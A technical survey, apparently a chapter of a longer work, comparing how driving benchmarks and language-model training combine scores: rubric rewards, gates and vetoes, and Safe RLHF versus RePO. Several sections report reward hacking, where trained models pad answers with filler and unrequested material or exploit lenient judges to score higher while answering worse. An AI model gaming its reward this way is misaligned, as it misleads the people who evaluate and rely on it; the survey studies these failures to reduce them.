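C counts only collisions that are the car's fault, such as driving into something in front of it. It is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the area where it may drive, and 1 otherwise. The terms in brackets range from 0 to 1, and the time-to-collision term drops to 0 when the car comes too close to an impact. A second version, released in 2025, adds multipliers for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights.

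Within one scene, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian. The terms in brackets can still offset one another. A car that makes full progress but narrowly misses a cyclist scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that stands still on an open road can also score 0.58, because it loses only the points for progress.

The benchmark averages scores over many scenes, which weakens the gate, as expected value did in synthesis. Standing still scores 0.58, a collision 0 and a perfect scene 1. Applying Knox and colleagues' test to these scores gives about 1.4 perfect scenes to make up for one collision, with standing still as the baseline. Under the summed reward for the intersection, it took five successful trips to make up for one collision.

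That comparison exaggerates the problem, since no serious entry stands still. A more realistic alternative is a slightly more cautious car that makes 80% of the possible progress, is otherwise perfect, and so scores 0.92 in every scene. A car that makes full progress gets the same average if it causes a collision in about 8% of scenes. Rubric-based training of language models uses similar gates.

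### Scores in use in 2026

Version 2.1 is still CARLA's current rule, but published scores are hard to compare. The Leaderboard advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) write in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that the official test server is inactive, so they use the 20 validation routes, which total about 250 kilometres. They call earlier test results flawed because the old formula encouraged early stopping, and they use the new formula without early stopping.

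Koran and colleagues added a module to TransFuser++ that estimates collision risk from video. They used two forms of its signal, one noisy and one that rose sharply only near danger. They tested the original system, two versions retrained briefly, each with one of these signals, and one version trained from scratch with the sharp signal.

| System | Distance driven (km) | Collisions per km | R | P | Driving score |
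|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.94 | 1.647 | 39.29 | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| Retrained, noisy signal | 89.86 | 1.871 | 36.18 | 0.187 | 4.440 |
| Retrained, sharp signal | 104.29 | 1.609 | 41.89 | 0.217 | 5.069 |
| From scratch, sharp signal | 111.50 | 1.583 | 46.41 | 0.199 | 4.881 |

The system with the noisy signal had 14% more collisions per kilometre than the original and drove a shorter distance, yet its driving score was almost the same. The system trained from scratch drove furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, but it ranked second because it had more infractions of other kinds. Under version 2.1 a vehicle collision counts as much as 1.75 red lights, so a system can make up for collisions by obeying traffic rules. The gap in collisions between the two best systems is under 2%, which could be chance, so the table is better evidence of how the formula behaves than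 of which car is safer.

All four systems crash about once every 600 metres. The routes are far harder than ordinary roads, with around 100 staged hazards each, but a car that crashed this often would be unacceptable on a real street. On a route where P is 0.182, the original system's level, one more pedestrian collision lowers the score by about 15%. The old rule would have halved it.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, repeat the criticism that the old score can fall as a car drives further at a constant infraction rate. They use the normalized score on the long validation routes and the official score on shorter ones. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. On the validation routes it completes 90.6% of the distance, compared with 92.35% for the rule-based expert. Its normalized score is 28.6, compared with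 the expert's 61.55, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from infractions.

On a set of medium-length routes, the planner PlanT 2.0 had an official score of 74.7 and the expert 73, although the planner's rate of pedestrian collisions was 0.03 and the expert's was zero. The expert completed every route, so it must have lost its points through other infractions. Because the score is a product, the planner's cleaner record on those infractions made up for hitting pedestrians. The difference of 1.7 points is small and the pedestrian collisions were few, so the two may be about equally good, but a rule that put pedestrians first would have ranked the expert higher.

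Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres each, also reports a *success rate*, the share of routes on which the car gets a perfect score. This is a strict "and", since the car must meet every requirement on a route for it to count. TransFuser++ has an average driving score of 84.21 there and a success rate of 67.27%, so the routes it failed still earned about 52 points on average.

The two measures can rank systems differently. PlanT 2.0 has a higher driving score (92.4 against 91.85) but a lower success rate (83.8% against 85.41%) than Think2Drive, a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Both gaps are within the variation between training runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that the success rate doesn't reflect how severe a failure is, so hitting a traffic cone and hitting a pedestrian both count as one failed route.

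## Language models trained on rubric scores

In NAVSIM, gates prevent a high progress score from making up for a collision within a scene. Developers who train language models on checklists also have to choose a formula for combining scores, and most have used a plain sum. Reinforcement learning works best on language models when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding. No program can check a reply to "My baby has a fever", so developers write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for that prompt, and a second language model, the *judge*, decides which criteria an answer meets.

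A formula then turns the judge's verdicts into one reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual one, a normalized weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights. The formula sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

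One rubric in the training data is for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, mentioning that the pain followed an accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash is worth 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs but includes the other two therefore scores five points more than one that gives only the warning signs.

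Most of the studies below train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question, compares their rewards, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions with this reward. They then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria, and computed two scores out of 100:

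- *Coverage* uses criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics.
- *Appropriateness* uses criteria on which physicians agreed, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. The researchers kept these criteria out of training.

Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports only coverage, which makes this training look successful.

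After training, the model's answers were nearly four times as long, at about 11,700 characters. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" had 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion is that the emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The drop does not depend on using a rubric for the evaluation. The researchers showed pairs of answers to two judges without any rubric and counted the pairs where a judge had a consistent preference. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the untrained model in 66% of these pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. (The "untrained" model is Qwen3-4B before the rubric training.)

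### Grouping the criteria

Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, the model gains more reward by adding easy advice than by working on its judgment of urgency.

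The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, which for a criterion about something to avoid means avoiding it. Group k then has the value Sₖ and the weight Wₖ:

- Sₖ = the product of qᵢ over the criteria in the group
- Wₖ = the sum of |wᵢ| over the criteria in the group

The reward is the weighted average of the group values:

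R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

This is an ordinary "and" within each group and a compensatory average across groups. Suppose that the model meets each criterion independently with probability pᵢ. The expected reward then rises with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / sum of all group weights) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

When three equally weighted criteria share a quarter of the total weight, the rate for each is always 0.083 under the plain sum. If they are grouped, the rate for one criterion is 0.20 when the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, and 0.0025 when it meets each of them 10% of the time. Easy advice therefore adds almost nothing to the reward when the model usually fails the rest of the group.

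Within a single answer, nothing can make up for a missing criterion in the same group. But over many answers, the expected value of a group is a product of probabilities, so a higher probability of meeting one criterion can make up for a lower probability of meeting another, at the same trade-off rate as in any product.

A high score on one group can also make up for failing another, as the researchers acknowledge. In the car accident example, the groups are recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails only the emergency group scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes the emergency and causes groups but fails the other two scores 0.76.

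In the full version of ProRubric, a language model also rewrites each group as a single description that ends in a *failure clause*, a list of conditions under which the group counts as failed. For the emergency group, these include calling the situation non-urgent and failing to tell the user not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits that advice gets zero for the group, the same score as one that tells them to stay at home.

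### Editing answers to test the reward

The researchers tested the rewards without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions in various ways and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. "Same criteria, grouped" keeps the criteria's original wording, and "grouped and rewritten" is the full method.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped and rewritten |
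|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Since a paraphrase changes the reward by about one point, changes of that size are probably noise. When the scores were summed, naming an item raised the reward by far more than deleting the key advice lowered it. If the two effects add up, an answer with both edits would score about six points higher than the original. Adding the needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion penalized it.

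Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but it did not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. The derivative suggests that this is probably because the untrained model failed most of the groups containing that advice, so deleting it changed nothing. Even with the full method, deleting the advice lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. The improvement seems to come mainly from no longer rewarding filler, and much less from penalizing answers for omitting the key advice.

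### Which changes helped

The researchers then trained the model with different rewards and compared the results. The table shows averages over three training runs for every model except the untrained one.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
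| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Grouped and rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Grouped and rewritten, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered slightly more and matched the full method.

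The partial-credit version, which scores each group from 0 to 3, did about as well as the pass-or-fail version, so the researchers don't claim that a strict "and" is the better operator. They think the successful versions work because none of them scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. A drawback of the single overall score is that any trade-off between criteria happens inside the judge model, so nobody can read the trade-off rate from a formula.

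Putting all the criteria in a single group worked as well on appropriateness but worse on coverage. The medical rubrics have around 30 criteria, and a model that met each one independently 90% of the time would meet them all in only about 4% of its answers. In training with one group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers got identical rewards, a severe form of shadowing that gave GRPO no signal to train on from those sets.

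Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Length may still be harmful, since the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But grouped rewards led to better answers that were longer than these, so length alone cannot explain the difference between grouped and summed rewards.

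The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria. They set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and gave criteria that rewarded needless tests a weight of −1. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would then carry about 38% of the total weight. Appropriateness did not improve with the new weights. Three ordinary criteria could still make up for one critical one, and the test did not cover much larger weights.

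At its strongest setting, a penalty for drifting away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 because the model had barely changed.

Fine-tuning on example answers gave the best medical results. The answers came with the training dataset, and each was the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with the full grouping method. Choosing among six answers by rubric score did no visible harm here, although optimizing the sum for 300 steps did. However, fine-tuning on the example answers lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 12 points.

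### Judges and subjects

Language models did all the grading. The summed reward made answers less appropriate with all three judges, but the size of the drop varied. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4), and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. With GPT-5.6-luna as judge, the grouped rewards scored between 20 and 23. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its agreement was lowest on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.

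The untrained model still scores higher on appropriateness than every version trained with a grouped reward. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the coverage criteria. Among the judges that saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the full method to the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear preference, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The researchers trace the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards adding material. Answers from the full method were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

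They also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and scored the answers on four general criteria, including focus and fit to the user's situation. The table shows how much this score changed from that of the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | Grouped and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

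In science, keeping the original criteria and changing only how their scores were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method, which also rewrites the criteria. The researchers suggest that science criteria call for actual derivations, and that a long list of such criteria in their original wording overloads the judge. Rewriting the criteria seems to matter as much in science as the rule for combining their scores.

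Naming an item did not raise the science reward, yet the scores still fell. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine, which encouraged the model to write more than users needed. On writing tasks, the summed score also rewarded extra material, but the answers improved, and the researchers do not settle why.

Compensation also did no harm on ResearchQA, which tests how many relevant topics an answer covers. The sum scored 62.9 and the full grouping method 61.1. A literature review that omits one method but covers ten others is still useful, so a sum is a reasonable rule for scoring one.

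### Missing criteria and lenient judges

A competing explanation is that the rubrics are incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science rubrics and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges. They separate two problems:

- *Verifier failure*: the training judge accepts criteria that stronger judges reject. The models exploited this more as training went on.
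- *Rubric-design limitations*: even strong judges that use the rubric favour answers that judges without it consider worse.

Better judges reduced the first problem but didn't solve the second. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. They attribute this difference to important kinds of failure that the rubric doesn't specify.

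*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment that added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The criterion had the average weight of a group, so with four groups it made up a fifth of the new total. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under the full method.

Adding the missing criterion to a plain sum helped about as much as grouping the existing criteria, and doing both helped more. This suggests that the rubrics were incomplete and that a plain sum was a poor way to combine their criteria. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so part of its gain comes from training on the test.

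Verifier failure probably played a part too. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite accepted the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it. After training with the sum, this share rose to about 45%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add biases to the judge on purpose and show that they can cause reward hacking.

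Grouping criteria could make this problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak judges repeatedly gave full credit for compound criteria that an answer met only in part, and a group of criteria is a compound criterion. In the edit test, partly meeting a criterion raised the reward by 3.3 points under the full method and by 2.2 under the sum. The difference is small but consistent with their finding.

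Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, focus on how criteria depend on one another. If a rubric has one criterion for the right drug and another for explaining how to take it, an answer that recommends the wrong drug can still get credit for the explanation. They call this *false credit propagation*. Their method uses a graph of which criteria are prerequisites for others, and withholds credit for a criterion when one of its prerequisites fails.

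A graph can be more precise than a group. In the drug example, it could withhold credit for the instructions when the drug is wrong, but still give credit for the right drug when the instructions are missing. A group gives no credit in either case. But a person or model has to label the dependencies for every rubric, whereas grouping only requires sorting the criteria by topic.

### Gates and vetoes on selected criteria

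Other researchers keep the weighted sum but multiply it by a gate on the most important criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion as essential or additional, so that success on additional criteria cannot make up for failing an essential one. The reward is the weighted sum, except that it becomes zero in either of these cases:

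- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- at least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1

An answer can therefore be slightly wrong on one essential criterion but not on two.

Because the gate uses rescaled scores, it can give zero to an almost perfect answer. To separate answers with similar scores, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the set of sampled answers. If every answer is above the threshold, the worst one gets 0.5 and the best one gets 1. Suppose that one answer scores 0.95 on both essential criteria and all the others score 0.99. Its rescaled scores are both 0.5, so the gate gives it zero. The same answer could pass the gate in a set of weaker answers.

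With each of three training datasets, Yu and colleagues' method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than training that checks only the final answer. Those gains come from the whole method, which also uses programs to check criteria where possible and hides the correct answer from the model that extracts values for those checks.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by a stronger model, GPT-4.1. If the judge finds that the answer exploits a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. The reward is

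(share of all criteria met) × (1 if the answer violates no added criterion, otherwise 0).

An answer that meets ten ordinary criteria and violates one added criterion would score 0.91 under an equally weighted average, but the veto reduces its score to zero. This veto is a gate because it depends only on the answer itself, whereas ELECTRE's veto depends on how far one option trails another.

The veto covers only the tricks that the judge has already detected, and a mistaken rule would give good answers a score of zero. Li and colleagues report that their method did best of those they compared on three instruction-following benchmarks. It was also the only one whose win rate against the reference answers kept rising through 300 training steps. They attribute these results to the whole procedure, including a part that sharpens the criteria when the judge detects no trick.

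### Remedies that keep the sum

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step to stop the model from learning a fixed template that satisfies the whole checklist. They score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair.

Dropping criteria makes the reward less predictable but does not change its trade-offs on average. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the first is essential. Answer A meets all except the first, and answer B meets only the first five. The table shows their scores under four rules. The grouped rule puts the first five criteria in one group and the rest in another.

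| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Half the criteria dropped, average over all draws | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two groups of five | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gate or veto on the first criterion | 0 | 0.50 |

Half of the draws drop the essential criterion, and answer A then gets a perfect score. Dropout may still help against templates, but it doesn't fix compensation.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that score each criterion on a continuous scale instead of marking it yes or no. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. This gap can be much larger for some criteria than for others, so equal weights do not guarantee equal influence.

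Suppose that a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, and that meeting them raises their scores by 30, 10 and 10 points respectively. If the scores are otherwise equal, an answer that meets only the first criterion gains 10 points on average over the three. An answer that meets only the other two gains 6.7 and ranks lower. Because of the judge's confidence, the first criterion counts three times as much as each of the others, a ratio that nobody chose.

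Equalizing the gains made rankings worse, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalize them. The share of answer sets that one judge, Mistral-7B, ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues instead clip the scores, which limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. With a limit of 10 in the example, the answer that meets two criteria ranks first. Of the methods they compared, clipping ranked answers most accurately and, as a training reward, gave the best score on a writing benchmark.

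They define a correct ranking as one that places answers higher when they meet more criteria. Under that definition, answer A should rank above answer B in the table. Clipping makes the sum a more accurate count of the criteria met, which is useful if the designer wants a count.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average even for safety. It trains *agents*, language models that act through tools such as web search or file access. The reward averages four scores between −1 and 1, for safe tool use, safe inputs to the tools, safe replies and helpfulness. Breaking a strict rule lowers only the score that the rule belongs to. If that score falls to −1, the other three are perfect and the weights are equal, the reward is 0.5. An agent that breaks no strict rule and meets three quarters of the ordinary criteria in every category gets the same reward.

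Loye and colleagues found that, despite this compensation, the method did better than a stricter reward that multiplies yes-or-no conditions. For sensitive requests, for example, that reward is 1 only if the agent finishes, calls a tool and uses only safe tools. The average risk score is the mean of four safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Model | Before training | Product of conditions | Weighted average |
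|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | 24.6% | 28.2% |

The product's lower risk on GLM-4.7-Flash is misleading, because the model trained with it could no longer call tools properly and scored zero on a test of tool use. Training with the weighted average slightly raised the model's score on that test.

The comparison shows that a strict rule can fail when it gives the model too little to learn from. It does not show that sums are safer than products, since the two rewards also check different things and the averaged one is far more detailed. After training with the weighted average, Qwen3-8B still failed 47.3% of the time on one benchmark of malicious-instruction attacks.

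### Four formulas on the same answers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, trained a model to give emotional support in conversations that include images. Their judges score five qualities from 0 to 1: use of the images, recognition of the user's emotion, understanding of the situation, choice of support strategy, and quality of the final reply. The reward is

(average of the first three) × strategy × reply quality,

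and it is zero if the answer has the wrong format. Ren and colleagues call this formula non-compensatory, but like any product it rules out compensation completely only when strategy or reply quality scores zero.

To compare formulas, they collected 1,829 answers to 369 prompts and used each formula to select about the top quarter. They counted an answer as a *critical failure* if its strategy or reply score was in the lowest quarter of all the answers.

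| Formula | Critical failures among selected answers | Average strategy score | Average reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Minimum | 0.0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Average of three × strategy × reply | 0.0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

The average selected 11 answers with critical failures, and the other formulas selected none. This result is partly built into the test, because a critical failure is defined using the same scores that the formulas combine. But on three measures that did not come from the judge, the 11 answers also scored between 2.9% and 9.4% lower than the answers selected by the product formula.

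The geometric mean and the minimum avoided every critical failure, but the answers they selected had lower average strategy and reply scores than those the plain average selected. Both formulas also penalize a weak score on images or emotion, so they reject some answers with a good strategy. The product formula did best on both scores because it averages the qualities that matter less and multiplies by the two that matter most.

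These figures come from ranking existing answers across all prompts, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, an answer with a critical failure got the highest training signal in 14.9% of cases under the average and in 11.1% under the product formula. Some prompts probably produced only weak answers, so no formula could have selected a good one for them.

Ren and colleagues also trained a version without the product formula. It scored 0.406 on DIFF-EPITOME, an automatic measure of empathy where lower is better, compared with 0.364 for the version with the formula. The other five automatic measures changed by less than a point, and one slightly favoured the version without the formula.

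## Language models trained under an average safety limit

Rubrics combine criteria within one answer. A developer who wants a safe model also needs the answer to every prompt to be safe, which is a conjunction across answers. A widely used training method replaces this conjunction with a limit on average harm.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. For example, refusing to explain how to become a serial killer is less helpful than explaining it, but also less harmful. People agreed more often on the separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall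 preference (62%).

From these judgements, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, which gives each answer a helpfulness score r, and a *cost model*, which gives it a harm score c. Under the cost model, the probability that people find answer A more harmful than answer B is

σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Comparisons like this determine only the differences between costs, so adding 3 to every cost would change nothing. To give zero a meaning, the researchers also collected a yes-or-no safety label for each answer, which was "safe" only if the answer posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. The probability that an answer with cost c is harmful is then σ(c), and the answer is classified as safe if c is zero or less.

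The stated goal of Safe RLHF was to maximize the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Its developers found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead required the average cost to be at most −d, where d is a safety margin that the designer chooses.

A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, enforces the limit. Training maximizes the average of r − λc. It also raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. At any moment, λ extra points of reward make up for one extra point of cost.

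Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Between rounds, they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Dai's team also compared one round of the method with training on r − νc for seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable multiplier did.

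### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named the weakness of an average limit "safety compensation". Suppose the average cost must be at most 0, and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is unsafe. It would still do so if a safety margin of 2.5 lowered the limit to −2.5.

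Very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones through the multiplier λ. When λ is fixed, the score r − λc treats each answer separately, so an unsafe answer loses λc however safe the others are. But very safe answers pull the average cost below the limit, which lowers λ and reduces the penalty for harm on every prompt. The score also rises as much when a cost falls from −10 to −11 as when one falls from 5 to 4. A model can therefore meet the limit by becoming more restrictive on prompts it already handles safely.

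Peng and colleagues tested this by training Alpaca-7B on prompts where its average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method.

### Counting only the harm

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part:

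{c}⁺ = max(c, 0)

With {c}⁺, costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Since {c}⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if the model gives unsafe answers with probability zero. Limiting this average to zero is therefore the same as limiting the cost of every answer to zero.

This is the basis of the paper's equivalence theorem. Maximizing the average reward subject to c ≤ 0 for every answer is equivalent to solving

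min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[r] + βK + λE[{c}⁺].

E denotes an average over prompts and answers, and βK is a penalty for drifting from the original model. The proof compares two cases. If the policy never gives an unsafe answer, the last term is zero for every λ, and only the ordinary objective remains. If it sometimes gives one, the last term grows without bound as λ rises, so the maximum is infinite and the minimization never selects that policy.

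In practice, each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm splits the batch into safe answers (c ≤ 0) and unsafe ones.
3. For the safe answers, it pursues reward alone.
4. For the unsafe answers, it pursues (reward term − λ × cost term)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the two terms have equal weight, and with λ = 15 the cost term has 15/16 of the weight.
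5. It raises λ in proportion to the batch average of {c}⁺, up to a cap.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this λ never falls, so a run of very safe answers cannot make harm cheaper again.

The cost term compares an answer's cost with the expected cost, not with zero. If the expected cost is 8 and the answer's cost is 5, the cost term makes that answer more likely, even though it is unsafe. This rewards the model for partial progress, which a strict gate would not do.

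### Results on two models

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other and also uses an average limit. The table shows the change in average reward, the average cost, and the share of answers rated unsafe by the cost model and by GPT-4o. Llama3.2-3B had already had basic training on example answers.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Unsafe (cost model) | Unsafe (GPT-4o) |
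|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF had an average safety cost of −12.50, well below the limit, but nearly one in ten of its answers was unsafe. RePO more than halved that share and also raised helpfulness.

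The cost model's figures make all the methods look safer than they are, because the same cost model supplied the training signal. GPT-4o rated far more answers unsafe, though partly because it judged different prompts, most of which invited harmful answers. It still ranked RePO safest on both trained models.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from ignoring negative costs. Peng and colleagues say their comparison with Safe RLHF tests only that change, but on Llama3.2-3B they also trained the language model with a learning rate 2.5 times as high. RePO also lowered the average cost, which would reduce unsafe answers under any method. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama3.2-3B ended with almost the same average cost, and their shares of unsafe answers were also close (9.4% and 8.5%). The training runs that started below the limit are better evidence, because the average limit put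 little pressure on Safe RLHF to improve in those runs.

### Harm still has a price

The theorem requires that λ can grow without bound, but Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. With a finite λ, an unsafe answer with harm score c scores higher than a safe one if its extra reward exceeds λc. At λ = 15, an answer with a harm score of 0.2 loses 3 points, so it outranks any safe answer whose reward is more than 3 points lower. They also scaled the reward signal down to a tenth for Alpaca-7B, which makes the penalty for harm about ten times larger relative to reward. But as with penalties for rare accidents, a large enough reward can still outweigh any fixed penalty.

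RePO therefore stops very safe answers to other prompts from offsetting an unsafe answer, but the unsafe answer's own helpfulness can still offset it.

RePO also depends more than Safe RLHF on where the cost model puts zero. If the model wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, RePO applies no penalty, whereas Safe RLHF still rewards lowering that cost further. Such errors are common. Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, but the next two were only about 85% accurate. A designer could protect against small errors by penalizing any cost above, say, −2, but more of the harmless answers would then count as violations.

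Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Dai and colleagues' training method causes their cost model to give some safe answers a positive cost. When people compare two safe answers, the model learns to give the slightly less safe one a higher cost. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In Pandit and colleagues' five-answer example, a safe answer ends up with a positive cost.

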